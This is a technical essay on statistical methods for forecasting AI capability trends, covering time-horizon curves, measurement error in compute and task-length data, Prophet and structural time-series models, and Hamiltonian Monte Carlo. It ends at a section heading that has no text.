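The AI Futures Model sets the shape of the trend with one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor d. It works like the AI 2027 curve, with d in place of 1 − α and progress in effective compute in place of calendar time. A d of 1 gives steady exponential growth with effective compute, and any lower value leads to an infinite horizon.

Going from a 5-hour horizon to 125 working years takes about 15.6 doublings. Together they require 15.6 times as much progress as the first doubling at d = 1, about 9.1 times as much at 0.92 and about 6.1 times as much at 0.85. The effect on dates is larger still, because the extra progress is needed in years when the model expects compute and staff to grow more slowly, and it also delays the point at which AI takes over coding and speeds up the rest. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moves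 the arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With parameters chosen to reproduce a 2027 arrival, changing d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

### Argument and data

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) chooses a superexponential curve because of an argument from the AI 2027 dispute, that an AI better than people at every task length has an infinite time horizon. In a post for METR, one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors calls this a good argument but says there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. The same author notes that changing d alone can move the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

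The best argument against superexponential growth is that errors limit an AI's horizon. If an AI has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work, its 50% horizon is about 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so halving it at regular intervals gives exponential growth, and the horizon is infinite only when the error rate is zero. Whether growth is superexponential depends on how many mistakes are really fatal. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that superexponential growth will begin at a lower level of general ability for software tasks that are easy to check, because AI can more easily spot its mistakes on them and recover.

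Even if the argument for infinity is right, growth could stay exponential until the last few doublings, which would fit both that argument and the record. A singularity in a fitted curve isn't evidence for infinity either. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two millennia of world population data and got a singularity on Friday 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*).

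Li and colleagues also work out how much data it takes to detect acceleration. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and each raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by ℓ. To tell this from a constant rate, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, an observer needs about

n = (12 × 1.645²/ℓ²)^(1/3)

improvements. If each improvement were a doubling of the time horizon and d were 0.92, ℓ would be 0.083 and n about 17. METR's entire record, from about three seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, covers about 14 doublings. Real doublings may arrive more regularly than the model assumes, which would make detection easier. But the formula also assumes that the observer knows ℓ and the starting rate and sees every improvement exactly, which nobody tracking AI does.

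So neither side can settle the shape yet, and a forecaster can average over shapes instead. The forecast is then a mixture,

p(ỹ | y) = Σₖ wₖ p(ỹ | y, Mₖ),

where ỹ is the future quantity and wₖ is the weight on curve k. The table applies this to a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030. It uses skewed distributions chosen to match Moss's means and intervals, so the percentages are approximate.

| Weights: linear / quadratic / power law / saturating | Chance by the end of 2030 |
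|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 / 0 | under 1% |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 15% |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 40% |
| 0 / 50 / 50 / 0 | 80% |

No row is the right one, but each shows its author's opinion about the shape of the trend, which a single interval from a single curve doesn't. The mixture also has no useful mean date, because the saturating curve almost never reaches the threshold. Li and colleagues find a similar problem within a single family of curves. The mean waiting time is infinite, even when an explosion is certain, if the growth exponent can be arbitrarily close to the value that separates explosion from ordinary growth. The median date and the probability of reaching the threshold by a given date are safer summaries.

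A forecaster can set the initial weights on the curves by judgment and update them as evidence arrives. When METR publishes a new horizon, the forecaster multiplies each curve's weight by the probability density that the curve had assigned to that value, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This amounts to using a Bayes factor computed only on new data, with the old posterior as its prior, so an arbitrarily wide starting prior for curvature distorts the weights much less. New data are hard to find, however. METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, according to Fithian, and the curves differ most at horizons longer than the current tasks can measure.

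## Measurement error in training compute, task lengths and scores

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss treated the human time for each task as exact, and forecasters who relate AI ability to training compute usually treat compute as exact too. Both are estimates. Human times are roughest for the longest tasks and compute figures for the newest AI models, which are the tasks and models that matter most to a forecast.

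A measurement-error model makes each true value an unknown with its own distribution and treats the recorded value as a noisy reading of it. Stan's *Measurement Error and Meta-Analysis*, a chapter of the language's user guide, describes the true values as missing data and recommends modelling the error when it is large relative to the quantity itself. For the effect of training compute on a benchmark score, the core of the program is three lines:

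```
model {
  x ~ normal(mu, tau);           // true log compute of each AI model
  w ~ normal(x, u);              // recorded log compute
  y ~ normal(a + b * x, sigma);  // score
}
```

The forecaster supplies w, y and the standard deviation of the recording errors, u. Stan infers everything else, including the true compute of each AI model. The first line applies partial pooling again, which pulls uncertain readings towards the average.

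### Why noise in an input flattens a slope

An ordinary regression puts the recorded value w where the true value x belongs. Suppose that w = x + u, with an error u that is independent of x, and that y = a + bx plus noise. The regression slope is the covariance of w and y divided by the variance of w. The error adds nothing to the covariance, which stays at bσx², but it raises the variance to σx² + σu². The slope is therefore

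b × σx²/(σx² + σu²).

The fraction is the attenuation factor. If true compute has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude across AI models and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If every tenfold increase in compute truly adds 10 points to a benchmark score, it would appear to add only 8. More data won't help, because the interval narrows around 8.

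The flatter slope is still the right one for predicting an AI model's score from an equally rough estimate of its compute. A forecaster who wants to know how much a company would gain by actually using ten times as much compute needs the slope of 10.

Some errors don't flatten the slope. An expert who knows little about a task may give a cautious guess near the average, so the true value x scatters around the guess w, with x = w + u and u independent of w. This is called Berkson error, and regressing y on w then gives the correct slope b. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out both cases for METR-style success curves. Zhao also notes that a modeller can't estimate the size of the error from the recorded lengths and AI results, and so needs other data, such as repeated measurements.

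### Noisy scores, shared bias and selective reporting

Noise in the outcome y leaves the slope right on average and only widens its interval, provided that the statistical model doesn't treat the data as more informative than they are. METR's curve treats an AI model's repeated attempts at a task as independent. If they were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% were. With a correlation of 0.1 between attempts, eight attempts carry as much information as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.1) = 4.7 independent ones.

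Scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index also have errors, which the original method described only crudely. In November 2026 Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian model. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, the new model gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

A bias that affects every measurement by the same proportion changes the level of a trend but not its growth rate. If all of METR's task lengths were 30% too short, every horizon would also be 30% too short, but the doubling time would be correct. A bias that changes over time does affect the growth rate. If recorded compute were right in 2020 and twice the true value in 2025, the error would add 0.06 orders of magnitude a year to the estimated growth rate. In a January list of the time-horizon metric's limitations, METR (2026) puts the error bars at about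 a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the latest AI models, but somewhat smaller for comparisons between AI models because their results are correlated.

Selective reporting can create such a bias. METR measures a task's length using only successful human attempts, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) repeats METR's caveat that this makes tasks look shorter than they are. If a task typically takes eight hours, people's times vary as much as in METR's estimate below, and everyone who would need more than 16 hours gives up, the remaining times average 6.2 hours. The bias would be worse for longer tasks if people were more likely to abandon them. When nobody succeeds, METR falls back on an expert's estimate, which it uses for 29% of tasks.

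### How Epoch estimates undisclosed compute

Companies also choose which training runs to describe. Epoch maintains the database of training compute that most forecasters use, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how its researchers fill the gaps. When they know an AI model's size and the amount of training data, they count the operations. For a language model, this is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data.

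Researchers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's peak speed and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves (usually 30–50%). OpenAI said that training its ImageGPT took about 2,500 V100-days, which is the number of V100 chips multiplied by the days they ran. Each V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations per second, so 30% utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

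Epoch gives each estimate a confidence grade, which it defines as a 90% interval. The table converts the grades to standard deviations, then to attenuation factors for two groups of AI models. The true spread is 1 order of magnitude in the first group and 0.5 in the second, as it might be for recent leading models.

| Grade | 90% interval | Error SD, orders of magnitude | Factor, spread of 1 | Factor, spread of 0.5 |
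|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3x | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Likely | within 10x | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Speculative | within 31x | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

These factors may be too pessimistic, because the grade describes whichever of compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain. But the estimates are poor for the most capable AI models. In 2025 Epoch AI listed 33 AI models that had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Using slightly different labels for the grades, it rated nine of the estimates as high-precision, none of them for an AI model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Eight of the 33, including o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting point of the toy model in the first section, Epoch worked from a hint that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" and estimated 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

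Epoch infers the training compute of many closed AI models from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-curve of score against compute to AI models with known compute and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. It then takes the median over many benchmarks. In tests on held-out AI models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.0). For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure was 10²⁴.

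These estimates can't be used in a regression of scores on compute, because they were calculated from the scores. If an AI model scores high because its algorithms are unusually good, the method overestimates its compute, which places it close to the regression curve. Epoch AI warns users to remove such estimates from these analyses. It also declined to infer compute for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because algorithms had improved since the models with known compute were released and the estimate would probably have been too high. Estimates from scores are less of a problem in a study of compute over time. Epoch AI used them for 11 AI models in its analysis of compute trends in China, judging that leaving out GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be worse.

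The Stan program above can handle a closed model without this circularity. If the forecaster omits the closed model's line for w, the program infers that model's compute from its score and the other AI models, with a suitably wide range, and doesn't count the result as new evidence about b. The program still assumes that the closed model follows the same curve as the others, which is doubtful for reasoning models such as o1.

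### The compute-slowdown forecast

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, provide a test of how much these errors matter. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve with the compute that companies spend on experiments. Since compute and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that

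future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth).

The ratio is estimated from OpenAI alone, using its tax filings and Epoch's data on its spending. The compute forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, which slow down from about 2028. With this slowdown, the time horizon at 50% reliability reaches one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability the delay is seven years. The model rules out AI speeding up its own development without extra compute, whereas many of the timeline models predict that this will happen.

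To get FLOP from dollars, Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used, at what price and at what utilisation. They regress compute on the date, which is known exactly, so random errors in compute don't attenuate the slope. If they had one compute figure for each year from 2018 to 2025, with independent errors at Epoch's best grade, the standard error of the growth rate would be 0.30/√42, or about 0.05 orders of magnitude a year. That is about 9% of the growth rate, since their compute and horizon trends have nearly the same slope, about 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. A conversion that gave a third of the true compute in 2018 and the right figure in 2025 would overstate growth by about 13%. Part of that error would cancel, because they assume that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at the rate they measured.

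A joint model would add roughly a tenth to the uncertainty in the growth rate after the slowdown. The assumptions have a larger effect. When Whitfill and colleagues let each extra order of magnitude of compute bring a smaller gain, as their data weakly suggest, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. The spending path also matters, and a joint model would give it its own distribution. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, so nobody has yet observed the forecast slowdown.

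Attenuation would matter more for their side estimate of algorithmic progress. They regressed the log of the horizon on the log of training compute for the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and got a slope of 0.454. They used the slope to calculate how much of the growth in horizons comes from compute and attributed the rest to algorithms, which gave an improvement of 3.5-fold a year. If errors in compute had flattened the slope by a fifth, the corrected estimate would be only about 2.1-fold a year. These families were a good choice because Epoch treats their compute as known. The 95% interval for the estimate is already 1.9-fold to 37-fold, and it does not account for errors in the compute of the other AI models in the calculation.

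### Noise in METR's task lengths

METR's horizons depend on task lengths, which have their own errors. METR compared successful attempts by different people at the same task and found that about 80% of single attempts fall within 3x of the true length. It also compared expert estimates with human times recorded later for the same tasks, and about 80% of the estimates were within 4x. On a natural-log scale, the standard deviations are 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. With two successful attempts, 80% of the averages fall within 2x of the true length.

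Most of the longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR recorded, for the same reason that noise flattens a slope. Suppose true lengths have a median of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 3 on the log scale. For expert estimates, the attenuation factor is 9/(9 + 1.1) = 0.89, and a task recorded at 24 hours would actually take about 16 on average. An AI model that succeeds on it is credited with completing a longer task than it did, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest AI models. The same noise lowers the 80% horizons, as noted earlier.

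METR first tried a crude correction, capping task lengths at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10–15%, but some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

### SIMEX, step by step

The second correction was SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation. It adds noise to see what noise does, then follows the pattern backwards to where there would be none. METR applied it as follows:

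1. Take the noise levels above as given. Assume that the errors are log-normal, and leave the shortest tasks unchanged because METR timed them differently.
2. Multiply every other task length by a random error with m times the variance of the existing noise, and do this 200 times for each value of m.
3. Refit the success curve to each altered data set and record the horizon.
4. Fit H(m) = H(0)e^(cm) to the results. The real data, which already contain one dose of noise, are at m = 0.
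5. Remove that dose by setting m = −1, which gives H(0)e^(−c).

The correction lowers Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This means c is about 0.45 and one extra dose of noise raised the horizon by 57% on average. But the effect in individual simulations with that dose ranged from nothing to a 150% increase, so METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%. The correction raises the model's 80% horizon by 9%. It hardly changes the 50% horizon of any model before Claude Opus 4.5.

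The correction also brings the competing curves closer together. With a slope shared by all AI models, Opus 4.6's horizon was about 8 hours 20 minutes before correction, and SIMEX lowers it by 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. After correction, four different curves give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, or a little over five hours if METR uses only private tasks. Some of the disagreement between the curves therefore probably came from differences in their sensitivity to noise. The corrected figure also fits the toy model's forecast better, which gave a 29% chance of a horizon of at least 7 hours 38 minutes, against 5% for the headline figure.

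SIMEX can wrongly correct for Berkson errors, which need no correction, and running more simulations doesn't fix this. Zhao shows that adding noise produces the same kind of rising curve when the existing errors are Berkson errors. In Zhao's example, with noise at METR's two levels, extrapolating back to m = −1 over-corrects the quantity under study by 5.5% and 9.9%. METR could check which kind of error its expert estimates have by using the tasks that have both an estimate and a human time. If the log of the human time rises one for one with the log of the estimate, the errors are Berkson errors, while a slope below one would point to the ordinary kind.

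### Modelling the human attempts directly

Moss wanted to add a layer for human times to his Stan model but thought the public data included only one time per task. The data science student who fitted the broken line described earlier found the individual attempts in METR's public repository and built that layer.

The student compared three distributions for the errors using ELPD-LOO, which scores predictions of left-out observations. A Student-t distribution, which allows for occasional extreme values, scored best at −1,097.5, followed by a log-normal at −1,164.9 and a Weibull, which Moss had suggested, at −1,219.3. These gaps are much larger than the six points that separate Moss's growth curves. On the log scale, the real errors have a long tail of very slow attempts, while a Weibull always has its long tail on the fast side. The Student-t is symmetric, so it doesn't reproduce the skew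 either, but its heavy tails accommodate the extremes.

This matters for individual tasks because one very slow attempt distorts an average. If three people take 1, 1.2 and 12 hours, METR's geometric mean is 2.4 hours. A Student-t model with a scale of 0.5 and three degrees of freedom gives about 1.3 hours. METR's SIMEX simulations drew log-normal errors, so they probably understate how often a task length is badly wrong.

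The student also widened the assumed error of expert estimates from 0.8 to 1.25 on the log scale, the figure Barry had heard, and says the results hardly changed, though nobody has reviewed the work. Even a good error layer leaves one ambiguity. If AI models keep failing a task that METR recorded at two hours, the task may really take people eight hours, or it may take two and be unusually hard for AI. The AI results look the same in both cases, so more people need to attempt the task to tell them apart.

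## Prophet and structural time-series models

Prophet, a free forecasting tool that Facebook released in 2017, supplies a finished Stan program, whereas the corrections for measurement error all required someone to write more of the statistical model. The user passes in a column of dates and a column of values, and Prophet returns a forecast with an interval around it. This takes a few lines of Python or R and no knowledge of Stan. But the user accepts Prophet's built-in assumptions about how a series behaves, which came from business data such as daily page views.

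### The four components

Sean Taylor and Benjamin Letham, who built Prophet at Facebook, described it in *Forecasting at Scale* (2018). The value at time t is a sum:

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε(t),

where g is the trend, s is seasonality, h is the effect of holidays and ε is normally distributed noise. Seasonality is a sum of sine and cosine waves,

s(t) = Σₙ [aₙ cos(2πnt/P) + bₙ sin(2πnt/P)],

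where P is the length of the cycle. Prophet uses 10 pairs of waves for a yearly cycle and 3 for a weekly one. Each holiday on the user's list adds its own constant to the days on which it falls.

The trend is a straight line that can bend at certain dates, called changepoints. In a slightly shorter form than Taylor and Letham's,

g(t) = m + kt + Σⱼ δⱼ max(0, t − sⱼ),

where m is the starting level, k the starting slope, and δⱼ the change in slope at date sⱼ. By default, according to Facebook's *Trend Changepoints*, Prophet places 25 possible changepoints evenly over the first 80% of the series. It leaves the last 20% free of them so that a late fluctuation doesn't set the slope of the whole forecast.

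Each slope change δⱼ has a Laplace prior, with density proportional to exp(−|δⱼ|/τ). It has a sharp peak at zero and thicker tails than a normal distribution, so it favours a few large changes over many small ones. The scale τ defaults to 0.05. Prophet rescales time to run from 0 to 1 and divides the values by their maximum absolute value, so a slope change of 0.05 would move the series by 5% of that maximum over a period as long as the history.

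Prophet also offers a saturating trend, a logistic curve C/(1 + exp(−k(t − m))) whose growth rate k can change at the same dates. The user has to supply the ceiling C, and the code in Facebook's *R/prophet.R* stops with an error if it is missing. A forecaster therefore can't use Prophet to estimate whether AI progress will level off, or at what level.

### What the default interval leaves out

In *Facebook's Prophet uses Stan* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Taylor explained that Stan let his team keep the model separate from the optimisation code and use the same procedure in Python and R. Prophet returns only the MAP estimate unless the user asks for posterior samples. The Laplace prior sets most slope changes in this estimate to exactly zero, and Prophet treats the rest as detected.

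Prophet computes its forecast interval by simulating future changepoints. It assumes that they will occur as often as the possible changepoints in the history, and draws their sizes from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the average size of the fitted changes, including zeros. The trend changes slope at different dates in each simulation, and Prophet takes percentiles over 1,000 simulations.

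The resulting 80% interval accounts for observation noise and future changes in the trend's slope, but not for uncertainty about the seasonal pattern or the current slope. Facebook's *Uncertainty Intervals* warns users not to expect accurate coverage, because Prophet assumes that future slope changes will match past ones in frequency and size, which is probably false. Setting `mcmc_samples` above zero replaces the point estimate with full sampling, covered in the next section, and adds the missing parameter uncertainty. Facebook estimates that this takes minutes instead of seconds.

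### Level and slope that drift

A structural time-series model also splits a series into trend, seasonality and other parts, but its trend has no fixed bends. The level and the slope are hidden quantities that change a little at every step:

y_t = μ_t + ε_t

μ_{t+1} = μ_t + v_t + η_t

v_{t+1} = v_t + ζ_t

Here μ is the level, v is the slope, and ε, η and ζ are independent normal errors. The slope is constant if the variance of ζ is zero and follows the most recent data closely if that variance is large. Fitting the model to the history estimates these variances, and therefore how unstable the trend is.

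Steven Scott and Hal Varian of Google added a regression to a structural time-series model in 2014 to estimate current economic figures from many Google search series before the official statistics come out. Their prior gives each search series a substantial chance of having no effect, which keeps the regression manageable when candidate predictors outnumber observations. CausalImpact, released by Kay Brodersen and colleagues at Google, uses the same kind of model to measure the effect of an event such as an advertising campaign. It fits the model to data from before the event, forecasts what would have happened without it, and subtracts that forecast from what did happen. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the forecast, and it fails if the event also affected the series used as controls.

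TensorFlow Probability has a module of ready-made structural components, and the PyMC Extras package has a similar one for PyMC. Both use the Kalman filter, which computes the exact distribution of the hidden levels and slopes given the variances, so the sampler only has to explore the variances and a few other parameters. NumPyro users can write the recursion directly with the `scan` function and sample the hidden states too.

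Some newer tools keep Prophet's design but change how they fit it. Vangja, a package in which users build a forecast by adding and multiplying components, offers both full sampling and point estimates. Its documentation explains that a point estimate leaves no posterior draws, so intervals have to come from elsewhere. NeuralProphet adds autoregression, so recent values feed directly into the next forecast. Meta's paper *NeuralProphet* recommends this where the near future depends on the current state, as with energy use or traffic. Prophet has no such term, so its forecast starts from the fitted trend even when the latest values are well above it.

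### Accuracy against other methods

Prophet suits retail sales, which have the holiday effects and weekly cycles it was built to model, much better than financial prices, which have little seasonality and wander unpredictably.

Forecasters who want an automatic tool can now also use a model pretrained on a very large collection of series, without fitting it to their own. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) compared one such model, Google's TimesFM-3, with classical methods. These included automatic ARIMA, which predicts a series from its own past values and errors, and ETS, a family of exponential-smoothing models that give recent data more weight. The comparison used mostly simulated series, and the researchers registered part of the plan in advance.

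| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Worst case, forecasting 12 steps ahead | TimesFM-3's error was 1.31 times that of the best method; every classical method's was at least 2.2 times |
| Seasonal ARIMA data with four or more full cycles | Automatic ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate |
| Forecasts 25 to 48 steps ahead | Automatic ARIMA had the smaller worst case |
| 1,000 long monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition | TimesFM-3 was level with the fifth- to seventh-ranked entries |
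| 101 US economic series from 2025–2026, after the model's documented training data | TimesFM-3 was level with the classical methods |

The last row is the fairest test of real forecasting because the answers can't have been in the pretrained model's training data, and there the model had no advantage. Its strength was in avoiding very bad forecasts, but the researchers compiled the worst-case summary only after seeing the results, and the other four pretrained models they tested didn't share this strength. At the longer range, the three pretrained models they ran forecast a decline for series that had leveled off.

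The classical methods, automatic ARIMA and ETS, failed worst when they selected a seasonal model from 24 monthly values, because two yearly cycles aren't enough to estimate one. Prophet's automatic settings can cause the same problem with even less data.

### Ten time horizons in Prophet

Suppose a forecaster has time horizons for ten AI models, released 0, 0.3, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0, 2.2, 2.5, 2.8 and 3.0 years after the first. In this invented series, the horizon starts at 4 minutes, doubles every eight months for two years, then doubles every four months and ends at 256 minutes. The measurements scatter around this trend by 0.3 doublings, less than METR's error bars imply. The real METR data may contain a similar break in early 2024. If the faster pace continues, the horizon reaches 167 hours 1.8 years after the last measurement.

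The forecaster has to take logarithms, because Prophet's default trend is linear and would otherwise add a fixed number of minutes each year. Prophet also includes a yearly cycle by default when a series covers two years or more, which adds 20 coefficients to fit to ten data points. The curve can then pass through every point exactly. The estimated noise can shrink towards zero while the posterior density grows without limit, so the optimiser has no most probable value to find. The forecaster therefore has to turn the yearly cycle off.

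That leaves the trend. With ten rows, the rule in Prophet's code produces seven possible changepoints, at the second to eighth measurements. If growth had sped up after the eighth, Prophet could not have bent its line there. To keep the arithmetic short, give it the true break, two years in, as its only possible changepoint. Apart from the very weak priors on its other parameters, Prophet then picks the slope change δ that maximises

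−(n/2) ln(R + S(δ − δ̂)²) − |δ|/τ.

Here n is 10, and δ̂, the slope change that fits best without the prior, is 0.56 in Prophet's rescaled units. R, the squared error at δ̂, is 0.0141, and S, which sets how quickly the squared error grows as δ moves away from δ̂, is 0.054.

At the default τ of 0.05, the estimated slope change is exactly zero. The bent line makes the data about 53 times as probable as a straight line does, but the Laplace prior's density at a change of that size is about 1/77,000 of its density at zero. Full sampling hardly helps, since the posterior mean is only about 7% of the true change. The table shows how many years after the last measurement the horizon reaches 167 hours under each setting.

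| Changepoint prior scale τ | Data entered as log minutes | Data entered as log hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (default) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.15 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Changing τ moves the date by more than a year, and switching between minutes and hours can move it by almost a year. Switching units adds a constant to every logarithm, which changes the largest absolute value in the series, and Prophet divides by that value. In the Python version, the option `scaling='minmax'` removes this dependence, but the default τ would still produce a straight line. Facebook suggests adjusting τ when the fit looks too stiff or too flexible, and using cross-validation in automated settings. Ten points allow only a few cross-validation tests, none of which reaches two years ahead.

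At the default setting, the interval is worse than the date. Because the fitted history has no bend, Prophet simulates no bends in the future, and the 80% interval reflects only noise. It extends about 0.57 doublings (a factor of 1.5) either side of the line, whether the forecast is for next month or three years from now. The forecast also starts too low, at 177 minutes on the day when the bent line is at 256.

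Raising τ to 0.5 brings back some uncertainty about the trend, though of an odd kind. Prophet's forecast now includes an average of one slope change every three years, equally likely to be up or down, and about one in 17 of these changes turns growth into decline. Such a decline is impossible if the series records the longest horizon of any AI model so far.

### The same series with a drifting slope

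A structural model replaces the changepoint prior with a prior on how fast the slope drifts. Irregular release dates are easy to handle when a modeller writes it in Stan, because the drift can depend on the time between releases. The core of the program is:

```
model {
  s ~ normal(0, 1);    // drift of the slope
  slope[2:N] ~ normal(slope[1:(N-1)], s * sqrt(gap));
  y ~ normal(level, sigma);
}
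```

The vector `gap` holds the times between releases, and another block adds up the slopes to get `level`. Ready-made structural packages usually need evenly spaced rows, so a user would put the ten horizons on a monthly grid and mark the other months as missing.

If the slope follows a random walk whose change over one year has a standard deviation of s doublings a year, this drift alone gives a forecast h years ahead a standard deviation of s√(h³/3) doublings. The invented series has one slope change of 1.5 doublings a year in three years, which corresponds to an s of about 0.87. Two years ahead, the standard deviation is then 1.4 doublings, and the 80% interval spans a factor of 3.5 in each direction, compared with 1.5 under Prophet's default. Uncertainty about the present slope would widen the interval.

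The prior on s still matters, because ten points give little information about how much a slope drifts. But the model estimates a posterior for s and the forecast averages over its plausible values, whereas Prophet's user fixes τ at a single value. A modeller can also check the prior by simulating from it, or pool s with other series such as Epoch's Capabilities Index. The expected change in slope is zero, so the median forecast is exponential growth at the latest estimated rate. A forecaster who believes growth is superexponential must add that to the model.

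### Maintenance

Prophet has been in maintenance mode since version 1.4.0, released in August 2026, and accepts only bug fixes, dependency updates, and changes that bring the R package in line with the Python one. Version 1.5.0, released on 5 October 2026, consists mainly of fixes (Facebook, *Prophet*, Python Package Index). R users who install from CRAN get the older version 1.1.7 (Duong, Taylor and Letham, 2026, *prophet*).

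Prophet remains usable for series with strong seasonal effects and several seasons of history, which is the use its README recommends. Time horizons have neither. Future releases are also unlikely to add an input for each measurement's error or a prior on τ. A forecaster who needs these can write them directly in Stan, but then has to check that the sampler has worked.

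## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and how to tell when it has failed

Most of the Stan fits in earlier sections used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which physicists devised in the late 1980s to study the structure of protons and neutrons. In *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for (Physics) Dummies*, Mukherjee and Vats (2026) observe that ready-made software lets people run HMC without understanding how it works. These users depend on a few warnings, which are hard to interpret without a rough idea of the algorithm.

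### A ball on a surface

The negative log posterior is like a landscape in which more probable parameter values sit lower. A ball rests at the current values, θ. One iteration of HMC moves the ball as follows.

1. Give the ball a random push, by drawing a momentum r for each parameter from a standard normal distribution.
2. Let it roll for a number of short steps of size ε. Each "leapfrog" step changes the momentum by ε/2 times the gradient (the slope of the log posterior at θ), moves θ by ε × r, and then changes the momentum by ε/2 times the gradient at the new position.
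3. Compute the energy, H = −log posterior + r²/2 (with r² summed over parameters), at the start and end of the path. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). If the test fails, record the old θ again.

Without the push, the ball would roll to the lowest point, the MAP estimate, and stay there. With a push, it can also climb. A ball without friction would keep exactly the same energy, so the test would always accept. The leapfrog steps only approximate its path, and the test corrects for the error.

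The toy model from the first section has one parameter, the growth rate g, with posterior Normal(2.72, 0.40). The table shows one path with ε = 0.2 that starts at g = 2.50 with a push of 2.

| Step | g | Momentum | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.148 |
| 1 | 2.93 | 2.01 | 2.147 |
| 2 | 3.30 | 1.52 | 2.203 |
| 3 | 3.54 | 0.67 | 2.264 |
| 4 | 3.57 | −0.35 | 2.275 |

If the path ends after three steps, the test accepts g = 3.54 with probability exp(−0.116), or 89%. By the fourth step the ball has turned back, so further steps would mostly waste computation.

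For a normal posterior, the leapfrog path is stable only if the step size ε is less than twice the posterior standard deviation, or 0.81 here. At ε = 0.9, each step would multiply the ball's distance from the centre by about 2.6. Software reports this as a divergence.

### How NUTS chooses the path length

Early users of HMC had to choose the number of steps by trial and error. Hoffman and Gelman removed that choice in *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011). Their sampler, NUTS, extends the path by one step, then two, then four, picking at random each time whether to extend it forwards or backwards. It stops when the ends of the path start moving towards each other.

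The doubling scheme is needed because, if NUTS stopped as soon as the ball turned back, as at step 4 above, a path starting from the other end might stop somewhere else. The draws would then no longer follow the posterior. Betancourt (2017) explains in *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* that Stan has since changed how NUTS picks the next value from the path. Stan now favours points in proportion to exp(−H), which replaces the separate accept test and improves performance.

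Stan also runs a warm-up phase, whose draws it discards, to tune ε and to learn the scale of each parameter.

### Why the gradient matters

The older random-walk Metropolis algorithm jumps in a random direction and accepts or rejects the landing point. This works with two or three parameters but fails with many, because almost all directions lead somewhere improbable. Betancourt illustrates the geometry by dividing each parameter's range into three parts. The box around the most probable point then contains a third of the volume with one parameter, a 27th with three, and would contain one part in 23 trillion with the 28 parameters of a joint METR model. Density is highest at the centre but nearly all the volume is farther out, so most of the probability is in a thin shell in between. The gradient and the momentum together steer the ball along this shell.

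Hoffman and Gelman estimate that the computation needed for an independent draw grows roughly as D² for random-walk Metropolis and D^(5/4) for HMC, where D is the number of parameters. Going from 28 parameters to 500 therefore multiplies the computation by about 320 for random-walk Metropolis and 37 for HMC.

A gradient exists only for unknowns that vary continuously. If the unknown is which of K months contained a break in a trend, the ball can't roll from one month to the next. The modeller has to sum over the possibilities instead:

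p(y | θ) = Σₖ p(k) p(y | θ, k).

In Stan, this takes a short loop. Here `after[k]` holds the time elapsed since candidate month k, or zero for measurements before it.

```
model {
  vector[K] lp = log_prior;   // log prior of each month
  for (k in 1:K)
    lp[k] += normal_lpdf(y | a + b * t + d * after[k], sigma);
  target += log_sum_exp(lp);
}
```

Summing loses no information, because the terms in `lp` also give the posterior probability of each month. But it can require too much computation, since thirty linked yes-or-no unknowns have about a billion combinations. If instead each unknown affects only its own data point, the sum splits into thirty sums of two terms.

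### The warnings and their thresholds

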